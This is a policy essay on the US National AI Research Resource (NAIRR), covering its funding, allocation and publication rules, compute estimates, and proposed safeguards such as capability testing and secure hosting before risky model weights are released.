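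On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a national website for NAIRR, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force expected day-to-day operations to cost. The two budgets may not cover exactly the same work, but the difference suggests that NAIRR is still much smaller than its planners intended.

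The pilot has no permanent legal status, as MeriTalk noted in September, but the CREATE AI Act would give it one. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) on 29 April 2026. The House Science Committee approved its own version 29–0 on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of eleven AI bills from the committee had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also leads the House version of the CREATE AI Act, told Saxena that the bills could be combined for a vote in December. Both versions of the act will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless one becomes law first. The Senate text specifies no funding amount, so even a permanent NAIRR could stay small.

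### What researchers receive and who chooses them

A NAIRR project can receive time on government supercomputers or commercial clouds, specialised chips, datasets, software and technical help. It can also receive access to closed models. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the pilot's suppliers of model services. It also lists software from Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both support open models. It marks the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause", which shows that the pilot depends on what companies choose to contribute.

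For the pilot's first call, in 2024, applicants wrote up to three pages on their goals, their publication plans and the computing power they needed. Staff from the participating sites reviewed the requests. The NAIRR Pilot listed six criteria: fit with the call's theme, readiness, feasibility, need for the resources, the team's experience, and the estimated requirements. The theme was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but none of the criteria concerned the danger of what a project might produce. Federal officials in a programme management office set allocation policy, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*.

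The task force had planned a more elaborate system for the permanent NAIRR. Federal agencies would give some of the computing time to researchers they already funded, and the operating organisation would allocate the rest. Its staff could approve a "startup" request, worth about $1,000, within two weeks. Expert panels would judge larger requests every three months. The Senate bill would open applications to researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits, and to small businesses that have received federal funding.

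### Rules on publication, security and misuse

The first call required all project results to be "open and publishable". Teams were expected to publish in the scientific literature or otherwise share their results publicly, and the call referred anyone expecting to produce commercially valuable inventions to individual suppliers. Later terms go further. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells applicants to make "all project products" public "to the extent possible".

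The later terms do not settle whether a researcher should publish a trained model's weights. A trained model is plausibly a project product, so a researcher could reasonably read the terms as encouragement to publish the weights, but could also argue that publishing a dangerous model is not "possible" in any responsible sense. A team that trains a model to test a theory could probably meet the first call's requirement with a paper describing the method and results.

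The task force's plan made open source the default for products of federal funding, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data but none for dangerous capabilities. The Senate bill would only have NAIRR's managers "encourage" users to make their software open source. It does not mention weights, and people disagree about whether weights count as software. None of these provisions clearly requires a researcher to publish weights, and none forbids it.

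The security rules mostly concern people and data. In the first call, applicants were asked to declare export-controlled code, proprietary data and health records, and to list the citizenship of team members who needed accounts. The Senate bill would exclude anyone who works for or on behalf of certain foreign governments. These checks can keep a foreign agent from using an American supercomputer, but not from downloading a model that an approved user has published.

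The task force did plan an ethics board to advise on AI risks, among other subjects. But its proposed criteria for reviewing research concerned privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Under those criteria, a project that used patients' records would have received close attention, but one that trained a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses might have raised no concerns, because viral genomes are not personal data.

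A research programme can also respond to misuse by closing an account. ACCESS, a separate programme that shares research computers, reserves the right to suspend or end a user's access. That could stop a harmful training run before it finishes, but it would not affect weights the user had already posted.

### How far an allocation goes

Suppose that NAIRR gave one large project 100,000 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a chip that many laboratories use for training. (The figure is an example, not a standard NAIRR award.) An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that:

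10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour

The whole allocation would therefore supply about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, equivalent to running 11 chips continuously for a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model from xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 3,600 times as many.

The comparison with Grok 4 is reassuring about new frontier models but misleading about danger in general. The table applies the same rate to smaller jobs, using the training formula and model sizes given earlier.

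| Job | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | About 130 |
| Train one of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | 2.3 × 10²² | About 16,000 |
| Train the smaller Evo 2 | 1.0 × 10²³ | About 72,000 |
| Train the larger Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | About 1.6 million |
| Train Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 360 million |

Even the task force's $1,000 startup request might cover the first job, fine-tuning K3. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys 400 chip-hours, about three times the 130 that the formula gives. In practice the job would take more than 130, because K3 is so large that the work would have to be spread over dozens of chips, which would spend part of the time exchanging data. But the request is small enough that a reviewer might approve it with little scrutiny.

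The project with 100,000 hours could train the smaller Evo 2 from scratch and have hours left over. Using the whole allocation to train a biological model would exceed the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10²³ operations. The same allocation could train six language models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested a way of making open models safer. Because both projects could use the same number of chip-hours, NAIRR's reviewers would have to look at the training data and what the team planned to publish to tell them apart.

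### Access to models as a public resource

Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that NAIRR provide models as well as computing power. Their submission to the task force, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022), predicted that companies would become less willing to let outsiders download their largest models, so academics would need another way to study them.

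Heim and Anderljung proposed a platform on which researchers could use models over the internet without receiving the weights. NAIRR would host some models and companies would host others, and researchers could spend their computing budgets on either kind. Most models would be easy to use, but researchers would have to apply for access to those with a high potential for misuse, and NAIRR would monitor for suspicious activity. Heim and Anderljung also wanted the platform to let researchers fine-tune models and study their internal workings.

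The proposal would also have saved money. A university that could never afford to build a leading model could easily afford to test one for bias. Heim and Anderljung estimated that PaLM, a Google language model, had cost $9 million to $23 million to train. They thought that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had probably involved at most 10,000 questions and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each. At the price then, $0.06 per thousand tokens, those 400,000 tokens would have cost $24.

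Their prediction was half right. Companies keep their best models closed, but open-weight models have followed only months behind, so academics have had more to download than the proposal assumed. The pilot's services from OpenAI and Anthropic provide part of what Heim and Anderljung wanted. If NAIRR itself held fixed copies of the companies' models, researchers could also study how the models work and repeat each other's experiments later. But NAIRR would need strong security, and companies might refuse to hand over their most valuable models. Heim and Anderljung accepted that persuading companies would be hard and suggested paying them.

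The platform could be most useful for models that academics build themselves. A team that trained a model with a worrying ability would otherwise have to publish the weights or keep its work from other scientists. If NAIRR hosted the model, colleagues could test it and build on it while the weights stayed on NAIRR's computers. Academics also have less commercial reason to refuse, so Heim and Anderljung thought NAIRR could start with them and approach companies later.

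### Paying for inputs and paying for a model

Other public money pays for open models directly. NSF and NVIDIA awarded $152 million to a project led by Ai2 to support fully open models for scientific research. The Department of Energy's Genesis-Science-1 is another such effort. Sponsors of open models expect the models to be released publicly, whereas a NAIRR allocation may produce a paper, a dataset, a trained student or nothing.

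NAIRR can usually wait to consider the risks until a project proposes to publish a model, because most projects may never do so. A sponsor that has already promised the public an open model will find it awkward to withhold one after spending the money. Before training starts, the sponsor should agree with the developer on which tests the model must pass and what happens if it fails, such as whether the developer can offer hosted access instead.

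The right testing also depends on the kind of model the sponsor has funded. A few inexpensive tests would probably be enough for Olmo, but the department would need specialists if Genesis-Science-1 produced a model trained on hazardous biology or chemistry.

The deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. That alignment links the centre to the Department of Energy's work. The link consists of giving researchers computing power, data and training, and does not require a biologist with a NAIRR allocation to publish a model.

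### What support for NAIRR commits anyone to

A legislator can vote for NAIRR and still want companies to withhold dangerous frontier models. Researchers in the pilot can use closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the pilot's terms don't address what those companies should publish. Someone who accepts the 2023 plan in full also accepts open source as the default for what NAIRR's own users build. That default needs an exception for dangerous models, and Congress or NSF could add one without changing the rest of the programme. Support for NAIRR implies only that the public should normally be able to see research it has paid for.

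People who oppose dangerous releases do not have to oppose NAIRR either. Moonshot, Zhipu and Meta do not need its computers. Even if all 900 or so teams and educators in the pilot had received 100,000 hours each, which is very unlikely, their combined allocation would have been about a quarter of what Grok 4 took to train. Closing NAIRR would therefore do little to slow the development of frontier models. It would deprive outside researchers of a way to examine those models, and the pilot's first call gave priority to such work, including tests of AI systems and defences against attacks on them. Opponents of dangerous releases have better reason to ask for conditions on the few NAIRR projects that could produce a hazard.

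Such conditions are necessary even though NAIRR's users are academics. Suppose a university team uses NAIRR to find out how easily someone could turn Kimi K3 into a better hacking tool. The project has a good purpose and fits the theme of the first call, but if the team succeeds, it will have made a better hacking tool. OpenAI kept its own strengthened versions of gpt-oss private for this reason, whereas a doctoral student who has to make "all project products" public might post the model along with the paper. NAIRR knows who the researchers are and publishes their names and project summaries, which makes deliberate misuse less likely while the project lasts but does nothing to deter people who later download the weights.

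NAIRR does have some effect on open models. The pilot's 2026 priorities include "creating or developing open-source AI tools, models, datasets, and methods", according to slides from the Information Sciences Institute, and the AI Action Plan proposed expanding NAIRR as part of its policy on open models. Researchers can use NAIRR to adapt open models to new subjects, find their faults and train students who later work on them. This probably makes open models more useful and somewhat more numerous, without doing much for the largest ones.

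The number of projects does not indicate how large this effect is, because eight hundred projects could have produced hundreds of published models or only a handful. The pilot already requires each team to submit a final report of about three pages, so it could add a question on whether the team had published any weights and where. NSF could then include the total in the annual report that the Senate bill requires.

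### Release conditions and what they would cost

NAIRR could place conditions on the release of a few models while leaving most projects alone. Heim and Anderljung proposed stricter review for projects that use more computing power. A small project would describe its plans, accept a code of conduct and face occasional checks. A very large one might need an outside audit, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, and an agreed policy on publication. They also wanted different thresholds for different fields, because a leading protein-folding model takes much less computing power than a leading language model.

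This approach is sensible for new general models, but it doesn't work well for fine-tuning an existing one, which takes little compute. The 130-hour K3 job, for example, would fall in the lowest tier. NAIRR should therefore also ask about the subject of the work and the starting model, whatever the size of the request.

| Condition | Projects it should cover | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| State in the application whether the project will train or alter a model, with what data, and whether it will publish the weights | All | A few extra sentences |
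| Test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights | Those that use data on dangerous pathogens, train a model to attack computer systems, or approach the best open models in general ability | Weeks of delay, and specialist help that most universities lack |
| Keep the weights on NAIRR's computers and offer supervised access | Those whose models fail the test | Slower work, limits on some experiments, and fewer people able to repeat the results |
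| Delay publication until people have repaired the systems at risk | Hacking models whose danger is likely to fall | Missed deadlines, and the chance that another team publishes first |

The task force's plan already contains most of what the third condition would need. It proposes a secure part of NAIRR for sensitive data, where managers would approve people and projects and control what leaves the system. The managers could treat a dangerous model's weights like confidential health records. Scientists would run experiments inside the system and take out the results after someone had checked that the files did not include the weights.

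Testing would be the most expensive condition. Suppose 5% of the pilot's 900 teams and educators had each needed one $50,000 test over two and a half years. That is 18 tests and $900,000 a year, or nearly 13% of the operations centre's budget. The 5% and the $50,000 are guesses, but they show that NAIRR would need extra money for even a small testing programme. If NAIRR made researchers pay, those at poorer universities would avoid subjects that require a test, which would defeat part of NAIRR's purpose.

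Delay could be just as serious for a young scientist. Under the current terms, teams are expected to finish within 12 months, so a three-month test would use a quarter of the project. NAIRR could reduce the harm by letting the team publish its paper while the weights are under review, unless the paper explained how to reproduce the dangerous capability. It could also give the team an answer by a fixed date and extend the allocation if the testers were late.

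A team needs to know all this before it accepts the computing time. Once the team has copied the weights to its own machines, NAIRR can refuse it future allocations but has little power over what it publishes. The few projects likely to produce a dangerous model should therefore train in the secure system from the beginning, and the weights should leave that system only after the model has passed its test.
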